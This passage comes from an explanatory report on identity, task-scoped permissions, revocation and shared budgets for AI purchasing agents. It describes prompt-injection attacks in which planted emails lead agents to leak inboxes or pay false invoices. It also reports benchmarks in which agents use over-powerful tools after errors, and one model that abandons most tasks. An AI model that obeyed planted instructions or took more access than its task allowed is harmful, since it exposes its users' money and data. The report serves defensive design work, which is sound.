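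Even the names could be ambiguous, since the supplier may also have an agent called `purchasing-agent`. Jones and colleagues note that identifying an actor uniquely may require the issuer's name as well as the actor's. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify actors by type. The shipping company might not be able to tell whether a name in the chain belongs to a person or an agent. McGuinness proposes a common format, but this too is only a draft.

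The buyer may also have good reasons not to reveal the whole chain. The chain could show the shipping company which employees and agents handle purchasing, and anyone who collected enough chains could build a detailed picture of the buyer's business. South suggests cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove a single fact, such as its authority to order, without revealing its identity. Combining these methods with existing standards remains difficult. Some of the formats that Prasad and colleagues propose disclose only part of the chain, or only the current actor, but this leaves the shipping company less able to check the chain for itself.

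Microsoft, Okta and others have begun selling identity systems for agents, but South found that these systems had only limited ability to work together. Without common standards, an agent might need dozens of identities.

An agent that uses websites through a browser, as a person would, may bypass these standards. The website receives only an ordinary login session, without a token that has an `act` field. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their requests so that websites could recognise the platform they come from. This would help websites distinguish reputable agents from malicious bots, but it wouldn't show what the user had permitted the agent to do.

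Progress since the white paper seems to have been slow. In a March submission to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a continuing gap between the detailed answers that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They draw on more than 600 responses to the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

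The table has six rows instead of ten because it relies on Biometric Update's account, which describes the ten tenets together and doesn't list them one by one. The right-hand column applies the tenets to the purchasing agent as the four managers set it up.

| What the tenets require | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| An accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Only on the supplier portal, where it has an account in its own name |
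| A link back to whoever launched it | Missing from payments, because the API key doesn't identify anyone |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | The company can revoke its access, but the API key doesn't expire and the service account can edit every contract |
| Human involvement when the stakes are high | None of the managers required it |
| A separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try | Partial: the payments system checks the supplier records, but the agent can edit them |
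| A tamper-evident record of its actions that it can't alter | Partial: the services keep their own logs, but the agent can change the paperwork on the drive |

NIST intends the tenets to work together, with companies applying them according to the risk. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST also warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient". If the purchasing agent's only protection is an instruction not to pay unknown suppliers, a persuasive email might get the agent to pay one anyway.

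According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. NIST plans to build demonstrations with commercially available products and publish a practical guide. Until then, a company can use the tenets to find weaknesses in its own systems but may not be able to buy a product that fixes all of them.

In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says that standards for agent identity are much less mature than usual for a new project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. He says experts disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, though more favour adapting them. NIST is starting with basic requirements, such as identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated what.

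### What a perfect record would still miss

The company could still suffer most of the losses described in earlier sections even if it solved all of these problems, so that every instance and task had its own identifier, every service accepted delegated tokens, nobody could steal a token, and the agent couldn't alter the logs.

If one instance of the purchasing agent invents a supplier and pays it, the company can see that the same instance did both, which might help it recover the money. But the agent is permitted to take both steps, so nothing would prompt either service to stop them.

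The record could also be accurate and still mislead. If a fraudster emails a false invoice and the agent pays it, the delegation chain will contain the finance manager, the purchasing agent and the sub-agent. The fraudster won't appear, because the chain shows only whose authority the agent used. To find out what persuaded the agent to pay, an investigator would have to look at what it had read.

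One response is to have users sign their instructions. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a general instruction and then approves the specific purchase. For tasks the user authorised in advance, the agent can give the second approval itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly. If the manager signed an instruction to buy forty chairs from a particular supplier, a payment to anyone else would be easy to detect. An instruction to pay all outstanding invoices would provide much less protection.

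Even signed instructions don't limit the total. In the price-alert example, every order could have a valid token and match a manager's request, and the company could still exceed its limit. Someone still has to add up the orders, and more precise identifiers can make the excess harder to notice because the orders appear under fifty names instead of one.

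## Cutting access down to the task and taking it back

Good records help a company trace a bad payment, but to prevent one it has to limit what the agent can do. Companies usually set an agent's permissions once, when they deploy it, so the permissions have to cover every job the agent might get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead, and adjusting them as the task changes. If the purchasing agent only had to pay for forty chairs, it would be unable to edit contracts or place new orders.

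### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege. The table shows each level applied to paying the chair supplier's $6,000 invoice.

| Level | Question | For the chair payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | One for reading invoices and one for paying them |
| Call | Does the current step need this tool? | The agent can pay only after matching the invoice to an order |
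| Arguments | What exactly may the agent ask the tool to do? | Pay this supplier's account, up to $6,000 |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model? | The amount and due date, but no other supplier's bank details |
| Delegation | What does a sub-agent receive? | The right to make this payment and no other |

If a company stops at the first level, an agent whose only tool makes payments can still pay anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they let developers choose which tools an agent had but didn't check whether each call was authorised.

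Add-ons can also give an agent more access than it needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) went beyond what the user's task required. Restricting those skills cut excess actions in tests by 89%, and the agents could still do their legitimate work.

### Short-lived tokens for one task

Four mechanisms can enforce these levels, and a company can combine them. The simplest is to issue a new token for each task:

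1. The agent's software proves which program it is, using an identity that gives it no access to anything else.
2. It asks the authorization server for permission to pay the chair supplier up to $6,000.
3. The server checks who requested the task and whether company policy allows the payment.
4. The server issues a token that covers only this payment and expires in, say, ten minutes.
5. The agent pays. For the next invoice, it has to ask again.

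Surapani and colleagues keep the identity in step 1 separate from the permission in step 4 because an agent needs some credential before it can request others. If that first credential also gave access to company systems, it could become a master key.

Some tools for limiting access to a task already exist. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. An extension to OAuth lets a request include details of a specific transaction. But services still have no widely adopted way to describe a task's purpose, so a token can more easily cap a payment at $6,000 than restrict it to "furniture for the new office".

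### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server whenever it needs a narrower token for a sub-agent. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets the agent narrow the token without contacting the server. It contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that depends on all of them.

The signature uses a message authentication code (MAC), a function that combines a secret key with some text. Anyone with the key can compute the result, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the key. Suppose the server and the payments system share a secret key *k*:

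1. The server creates a token with an identifier and the signature s₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier).
2. The purchasing agent adds the caveat "only the chair supplier" and computes s₁ = MAC(s₀, caveat 1). It gives the sub-agent the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀.
3. The sub-agent can add "before 5 p.m." in the same way, with s₂ = MAC(s₁, caveat 2).
4. The payments system starts from *k* and recomputes each signature in turn. It makes the payment if the last one matches and the payment meets every caveat.

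The sub-agent can't remove the first caveat because it would need s₀, which it never received and can't compute from s₁. Each holder can therefore pass on no more access than it has, which is called attenuation.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a caveat works only if the service checking it can interpret it. A macaroon also has no record of how often it has been used. If the purchasing agent gives two sub-agents copies with a $6,000 limit, each can spend $6,000 unless something outside the token tracks their combined spending.

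### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can leak any credential it holds, for example by copying it into a log. Some designs therefore put an intermediary between the agent and the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate program carries out the operation.

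The purchasing company could use the second approach for its payments key:

1. The company gives the key to the intermediary and deletes every other copy.
2. The agent sends the intermediary the payee, the amount and the invoice number.
3. The finance manager approves those details.
4. The intermediary checks that the request matches the approval, pays with the key and returns only the result.

A malicious email can't make the agent reveal a key that only an intermediary holds, although it might still persuade the agent to request a bad payment. Deleting all other copies of the key is essential. An intermediary wouldn't have protected PocketOS, for example, while a stray token remained in one of its files. The intermediary also needs strong protection, since anyone who takes it over gets every key it holds.

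### Checking every call outside the model

Training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, but Surapani and colleagues argue that it can't be the only safeguard, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic and leaves no evidence of a policy decision. A check in ordinary software gives the same result every time.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of this kind. In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in a colleague's email. When the agent opens the email, it finds that it has to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent handles the job as follows:

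1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy. At first, the policy allows only a search for the colleague's email.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call, including its arguments, with the policy. It blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a new policy. Here it adds permission to read recent messages and post to Slack.
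4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

If the language model follows the planted instruction, it may propose a rule that lets the agent email the stranger. The solver will identify this as an expansion, so the agent can't send the email unless the approver accepts the rule.

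*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a stricter system for coding agents. It sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any agent opens a file, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Each sub-agent then gets its own permissions within that maximum, and every call must fall within the permissions of the agent that made it.

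The best place for such a check depends on what information it needs. A check close to the model has access to more of the task but is easier to bypass than one in the payments system, which may only be able to identify the credential the agent used. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks for this reason.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two public sets of tasks with planted instructions. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In ASB, which has ten scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

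Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. An older defence, which chose the agent's tools in advance but did not check their arguments, reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed by more and stopped fewer attacks. This supports checking arguments as well as tools. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

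The CapScope test was smaller but measured the drawbacks in more detail. Four agents worked together to fix a bug in a small Python project. One coordinated, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. The researchers planted instructions for actions that looked like ordinary project work but had nothing to do with the bug. They used five bugs and five places to plant the instructions, and ran each combination three times, for 75 runs under each arrangement.

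| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions did almost nothing to stop the attacks, because they didn't use any of those actions. The shared policy worked better, but it had to let every agent edit code because one of them needed to. CapScope could give that permission to the editor and withhold it from the agent running the tests. In the three attacks that succeeded, the sub-agent already had permission to carry out the planted instruction.

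CapScope blocked legitimate work in four of its seven failed runs. In two, the maximum permissions left out something the repair needed. In the other two, the agent running the tests worked out the right fix but wasn't allowed to make it, and the team never passed it to the editor. The remaining three runs fixed the bug but hit the time limit. The unrestricted agents also failed three times, so the difference in bugs fixed could be chance.

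The extra time is a clearer drawback. Runs took more than twice as long on average, partly because agents kept trying actions that CapScope had blocked. Someone watching might have stopped them sooner, but the test didn't allow for human approval. The test also used only one model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger projects or other agents.

We can't rank the two systems from these results because they were tested against different attacks. But both tests suggest that attacks are hardest to block when they resemble the agent's real job. This is a concern for the purchasing agent, since paying a false invoice looks much like paying a real one.

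### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

A policy check leaves the agent free to choose among the tools it is allowed to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose sensibly. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that could each do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can go through the normal HR process or bypass its checks by writing directly to the staff database. Six of the eleven models tested in the paper used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios.

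Parkinson and colleagues' October 2026 proposal, elastic least privilege, would give agents a reason to hold fewer permissions. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. It pays for extra permissions by the minute from a budget that refills over time. The agent can see the prices and return permissions early. If the budget runs out, it loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

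The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

- cost per minute = *s* × the total power of the borrowed permissions
- *s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already held during the session. In the proposal's example, reading has a power of 1 and writing has a power of 3. The forbidden combination comes from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If the agent has held one of these, *s* is 1.5, and if it has held two, *s* is 3. With all three, *s* would be infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

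Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and now has to fix a public project. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission, which lets the agent change things, raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only once it knows the fix, and returns both permissions promptly uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. These figures come from a simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that it works.

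Permissions count toward the forbidden combination even after the agent returns them, because it may retain what it read. This closes a loophole but also blocks some legitimate work. The purchasing agent has all three properties, so the rule would block it during ordinary work. Parkinson and colleagues would require either that its owner approve each exception or that a trusted process clean the data before a separate session uses it.

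In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to visible costs. They ran eight models on ToolPrivBench and labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce the costs. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry failed tools, with and without the labels. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

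The table shows the five larger models. "Escalated early" means the agent used an overly powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "finished safely" means it completed the task without using an overly powerful tool.

| Model | Escalated early, no help | With labels | With labels and instruction | Finished safely, no help | With labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
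| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels alone helped less than the early-escalation figures suggest. On several models, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek, agents mostly tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. With both the labels and the instruction, they more often retried and finished safely. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone did at least as well as the combination. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't reduce early escalation on any model.

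Tool errors caused most of the escalation in the two small Qwen models, the only escalation-prone models also tested without errors. They used an overly powerful tool in 6–8% of scenarios when every tool worked, but escalated early in 57–63% after errors. The PocketOS agent also escalated after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which was safe but left about 80% of tasks unfinished.

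These models weren't the newest available, and the tools were simulated. The results are still good reason to label tools, which takes little effort, and to keep enforcing limits as well. Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios safely, even under the best arrangement.

### Taking access back

An agent that makes only authorised calls may still keep its access for months after it stops needing it. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole life.

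**Expiry** is the most reliable way to take access back because nobody has to remember to revoke it. But a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through. Surapani and colleagues suggest also ending access after a certain number of uses or when the task is complete.

A company may need to cancel an agent's token before it expires, for example because someone has stolen it. If the payments system checks tokens only by verifying their signatures, it can keep accepting a token after the authorization server cancels it. A one-hour token cancelled after ten minutes could work for another fifty. Checking the token with the authorization server on every request fixes this but adds delay and makes every payment depend on that server. Even then, Parkinson and colleagues note, requests already in progress may still go through.

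Some services check a key only at login and then open a session. Cancelling the key stops new logins, but an agent that is already logged in can carry on until the session ends, so the company has to end the session too. Zhou and Zhang add that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent changes plans, and that an agent may keep a copy of data after losing access to the original.

Circumstances can also change while an approved action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's permissions. The order was approved under version 41, but the current version is 42, so the software that submits orders rejects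 it and requires a new approval. This worked in simulated trading, but the check has to happen right before the order takes effect.

**A second grant.** Suppose the purchasing agent and the travel agent both use the same payments sub-agent. If the finance manager withdraws the purchasing agent's access, the sub-agent should stop paying for chairs but continue paying for flights. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose access when a company withdraws a grant. If G is the network of all grants and *e* is the one withdrawn, they are:

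reach(G) − reach(G without *e*)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to someone entitled to give it. The formula removes an agent only if all the routes it could trace depended on *e*. The purchasing agent loses its access, while the sub-agent keeps what it received through the travel agent.

Simpler methods can cut off too much or too little. Cutting off everything below the purchasing agent would also stop the flights, while limiting the cutoff to the company's own agents would miss any at other companies that got their authority through the purchasing agent. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals and found that the simpler methods they compared couldn't reproduce the correct result.

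This works only if the payments system can distinguish the two grants. If the sub-agent makes every payment with one shared key, the payments system will still accept that key after the company withdraws the purchasing agent's grant. The rule is also wrong when the sub-agent itself has been compromised. In that case, the company should suspend it completely, whatever other grants it has. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping suspension separate from deletion so that the agent's records survive.

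### When nobody can foresee what an agent needs

A common objection to narrow permissions is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, because its next step depends on what it finds along the way. In the Progent example, the agent couldn't know it would need Slack until it had opened the email.

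The objection is partly right, but many needs are predictable. *CAPMAS* (2026) used a trained model to choose the permissions for each request from lists of 1,217 to 3,176. Agents received fewer than 0.5% of the listed permissions, and in over 90% of cases these included everything the request needed. This greatly reduced access, though up to one request in ten would have lacked a permission it needed.

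A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. An agent could find a supplier's address by reading either the mailbox or the document drive, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope ranks permissions by which ones contain others, then uses assigned costs to choose among the remaining options. The company therefore has to decide which access it considers riskier.

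An agent can start with few permissions and request more when it has needs that nobody predicted, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. Progent stopped more attacks and let agents complete more legitimate work when its policy could change during a task than when the policy was fixed at the start. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

The weak point is whoever approves the requests. An email that legitimately requires a new permission reaches the agent the same way as one that contains an attack. People also tend to approve requests, and Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything may not notice an unreasonable one.

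Surapani and colleagues recommend asking for approval only on important decisions and showing the approver the exact action, its details and the sources that influenced it. An approver can judge "Pay $6,000 to a supplier added this morning, based on an email from outside the company" much more easily than "Allow this action?"

### Narrow permissions can still combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that systems such as Progent and MiniScope focus on individual agents, while permissions spread across several agents may combine. In the invented-supplier fraud, one instance adds the supplier on Monday and another pays it on Thursday. Each could use a ten-minute token as narrow as its task allows, and the first token would have expired before the server issued the second.

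Some designs do look at combinations. Elastic least privilege counts everything an agent and its sub-agents have held during a session, and Zhou and Zhang describe another system that uses a session's history to reject forbidden combinations. But Monday's and Thursday's tasks are separate sessions, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't follow data passed to an unrelated agent. To catch the fraud, the company would still need to enforce separation of duties across all its agents and record who added each supplier. Narrow tokens also don't limit the company's total spending.

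## Keeping one limit when work is passed on

Suppose the purchasing agent has $100 to spend on office supplies. It splits the shopping list among ten sub-agents, and each inherits the $100 limit. Together, the sub-agents can spend $1,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

Many restrictions still work when copied to sub-agents. If ten sub-agents inherit a rule against editing contracts, none of them can edit a contract. A spending limit is different because agents use it up, and narrowable tokens such as macaroons don't track how much has been spent.

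### Sharing a budget or dividing it

One remedy is to have all the agents draw on the same budget. Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for its agent software, explains how to set this up. A developer names a budget and gives it a maximum amount of money, tokens or working time. All the agents that list this name in their settings share that budget. In Docker's example, two agents can spend three cents between them, rather than three cents each. Docker points out that with separate allowances, a run could multiply its spending just by starting more sub-agents.

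Docker's budgets limit what agents spend on running models, but not what they buy. The shared ledger in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's fifty-agent simulation showed that the same idea works for purchases.

A shared budget limits spending only as well as the software counts it. Docker's software checks the total between an agent's turns, so a run can exceed the budget by the cost of the turn in progress. The sample error message shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.0300. Models for which the software has no price add nothing to the total. The total also resets to zero if the server restarts, even if the agents resume an old conversation.

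*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. It proposes reserving a high estimate of each call's cost before making the call, much as the shared ledger does for orders. This prevents overruns as long as the estimates are high enough.

A company can also divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that passes on work also gives up part of its own budget. If it has $100 and gives a sub-agent $30, it has $70 left. Small programming errors can break this limit. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 that gave a sub-agent −$30 would have ended up with $130. The next version fixed the error.

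The effect of several limits on one agent also depends on how they combine. In Docker's software, they all apply, and the run stops at the first one it reaches. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, instead lets an agent do anything that any one of its policies allows. A temporary policy for emergencies therefore adds to what the agent can normally do, so AESP requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

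### Ceilings that can only fall

Sub-agents can multiply other risks besides spending. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a "delegation budget" with six ceilings, which the company sets at the start of a session:

- how many times agents can pass the work on
- the total "blast radius", a measure of potential damage
- irreversible actions
- how sensitive the data can be
- combining actions from different domains, such as finance and HR
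- the cost of computing

When an agent delegates work, each ceiling can fall or stay the same but can't rise. Otherwise, an agent that had reached a ceiling could start a sub-agent with a higher one and have it finish the job.

The agent doesn't decide the sub-agent's scope either. A gateway between the agents and the company's systems works it out:

sub-agent's scope = parent's scope ∩ what the sub-agent's role allows

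The symbol ∩ means that the sub-agent gets only what appears in both sets. Bans accumulate instead, so if the parent isn't allowed to combine two types of action, neither is the sub-agent. A malicious email might lead an agent to request a powerful sub-agent, but it can't change how the gateway calculates the sub-agent's permissions.

The ceiling on blast radius needs some arithmetic. The company gives each system a score from 0 to 1 for the damage an agent could do there, and each use adds the score to a running total. An agent can use a system only if:

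system's score ≤ agent's ceiling − total used so far

A sub-agent starts with the total that its parent had reached. Suppose the supplier portal scores 0.2 and the payments system scores 0.4. The finance manager asks the purchasing agent for chairs. It passes the job to a furniture sub-agent, which later passes the payment to a payments sub-agent. With invented ceilings, the three hops might look like this:

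| Agent | Ceiling | Total at start | Left | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Orders the chairs on the portal (0.2) |
| Furniture sub-agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Books delivery on the portal (0.2) |
| Payments sub-agent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Pays the supplier (0.4) |

After one payment, the payments sub-agent has used up its limit, so an attacker who took it over could make one payment at most. If its count had started from zero, it could have paid twice. The attacker could edit the supplier records only if the sub-agent's role allowed it and every agent above it in the chain had that permission too.

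Muruaga proves that the set of systems an agent can reach never grows from one hop to the next. He also tested the software on 99 scenarios of his own, with chains of two to eight hops, and it gave the expected result in all of them.

The proof covers one chain at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of the ten sub-agents. If the furniture sub-agent starts two payments sub-agents at once, each inherits a total of 0.4 and has 0.4 left, so each can make a payment. If both do, neither chain exceeds 0.8, but together the agents use 1.2, more than the 1.0 available for the session. To prevent this, the gateway would have to add both payments to one total before allowing either.

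A company would also need a separate limit on purchases, because none of the six ceilings covers them. The blast radius depends on the system, so a $60 payment counts as much toward it as a $6,000 payment. The totals reset with each session, as they do in Docker's software. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another got through.

### When messages go missing

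Even if a company divides its budget correctly, it can overspend when a program crashes or a message gets lost. Suppose an agent pays a $50 invoice but never receives the payment provider's confirmation. The agent tries again, and the company pays twice.

The usual remedy is to put the same identifier on both requests, so that the provider recognises the repeat and returns the original result. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger that works this way. The ledger also records each reservation before sending the provider a request for a payment instruction with its own limit, such as a single-use virtual card. The identifier only prevents duplicates of the same payment, so two different payments could still spend the same $50.

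This can happen when software returns money to the budget too early, as Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain. Here is their example with dollar amounts added. A company has $100 to spend and gives $50 each to two workers, A and B:

1. B spends its $50.
2. A sends a $50 payment, but no reply arrives.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns its $50 to the budget.
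4. B receives that $50 and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The company has now spent $150. A longer wait at step 3 would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out, because, as with the airline's hotel bookings, a missing reply doesn't prove that nothing happened.

A broken network connection can also split the agents into two groups that can't communicate. If each group's record shows $50 left, each can spend $50 and then record a balance of zero. When the connection returns, the combined record also shows zero, so the accounts look correct even though the company has spent $100.

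Zhu and Wang prove that no design can avoid this while letting either group spend the last $50 on its own. If only one group wants the money, that group has to be able to spend it. But neither can find out whether the other wants it, so if both do, both will spend it. The company has to decide in advance which group owns the money, or make both wait until they can communicate again.

### Credit with only one owner

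Zhu and Wang's October 2026 design gives every part of the budget exactly one owner. Suppose a coordinating agent has $100 and passes $40 to a branch, meaning a worker and any sub-agents it starts:

1. **Transfer.** The software deducts $40 from the coordinator's credit before sending it to the branch. Neither of them can spend the money while it is in transit.
2. **Reserve.** The branch wants to make a payment of up to $30. It first reserves the $30 and records the recipient, the maximum charge and a unique identifier.
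3. **Mark as uncertain.** Just before sending the payment, the software marks the $30 as uncertain and signs a permit for this payment only.
4. **Send.** A gateway checks the permit before accepting the payment. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the first result.
5. **Settle.** If the provider confirms a charge of $25, the software records $25 as spent and frees the other $5. If there is reliable proof that the payment didn't happen and never will, it frees all $30. Without either, the $30 stays uncertain, however long that lasts.

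The whole budget must always satisfy this equation:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

After step 3, for example, the coordinator has $60 available, the branch has $10, and $30 is uncertain, for a total of $100. An administrator who gives up on finding out whether the payment went through can write off the $30. Nobody can spend it after that, even if the payment later turns out to have failed.

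The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the program crashes between them, it may tie up $30 for a payment it never sent. If it sent the payment first and then crashed, the company's budget might not include that payment.

If a worker disappears, the company may want to give that worker's credit to a replacement. The gateway then refuses new requests from the old worker. A payment the gateway has already accepted may still go through, so the money for that payment does not move to the replacement.

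Combining budgets carries a similar risk. Suppose two branches send their results to one reviewer, along with records of what they have left to spend. If both records refer to the same $40, adding them would count that money twice. The design combines the budgets only after checking that they don't overlap.

Zhu and Wang first tested a small model of the payment process, with two units of credit and two agents. A program checked all 16,592 states the model could reach and found no violation. When they changed the model to return money after a timeout, the program found a failure within a few steps.

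They also built a prototype in which one program kept the budget and another acted as the gateway. They ran ten scenarios with nine forced program crashes in total, and a separate checker found no violations. The checker did detect overspending in a version that returned money after a timeout.

The tests ran on one computer and used no AI models or real payment providers. The prototype didn't pass credit between separate databases or merge it, so the evidence for those steps comes from the proofs and the small models. This is a significant gap because the main purpose of the design is to pass credit between agents.

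The design also requires a lot from payment providers, which have to enforce the maximum charge, recognise repeated requests and reliably report what happened to each payment. If a provider only sends receipts, one missing receipt could tie up money indefinitely. If the company relies on the agent's own reports, its records may show spending within budget when the real total is higher. As with any gateway, the agent must have no other key to the payments system.

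### One limit across several companies

Zhu and Wang's guarantee applies to each budget separately. If a company issues two overlapping budgets, agents can stay within both and still spend more than the company intended. Using several payment providers can have the same effect if each enforces its own cap. An agent with a $100 cap at each of ten providers can spend $1,000, just like the ten sub-agents.

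sysdesign-wiki, a website about system design, raises this problem with a payment protocol that has a monthly cap. It also asks whether the software that issues payment tokens or the provider that takes the money should reject a payment over the cap, and leaves the question open.

No payment provider can solve this alone, because each knows only about its own payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) warns that without a common standard, providers may build incompatible systems.

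The table compares three ways to apply one limit across several providers.

| Approach | Delay | Unused allowance | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central account approves every payment | Every payment waits for approval, and all of them stop if the account is unavailable | Little, because the agent can spend the money at any provider | The account's operator learns about every payment |
| Each provider gets a fixed share of the limit | None until a share runs out | Potentially a lot, because one provider can't use another's share | Each provider needs to know only its own share |
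| The agent shows providers a signed authorisation | Little, because each provider can check the signature itself | Little, but the total may exceed the limit | Each provider learns the terms, and may be able to link purchases |

Suppose the purchasing company has a limit of $10,000 a month and uses four providers. With a central account, the agent could spend the full $10,000 at any one of them. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a commercial version, in which Fireblocks keeps the keys and signs each payment within limits the company sets. These limits apply only to payments that go through Fireblocks.

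If the company divided the limit equally, each provider would have $2,500. The agent couldn't pay the $6,000 chair invoice through any one provider, even though the company had $10,000 available. Moving money between shares takes time, and some of the money may be impossible to move. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a $500 trip for which a task has claimed a $300 allowance. If the company later cancels the allowance, the $300 stays reserved, because the agent may already have spent it.

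A signed authorisation proves what the limit is but not how much of it is left. If the agent showed the same $10,000 authorisation to all four providers, each could accept it, leaving the company exposed to $40,000 of spending. To prevent this, the company would have to sign a separate, smaller authorisation for each provider or keep a central record of what the agent had spent. Signatures are therefore a useful addition to the other two approaches but can't replace them.

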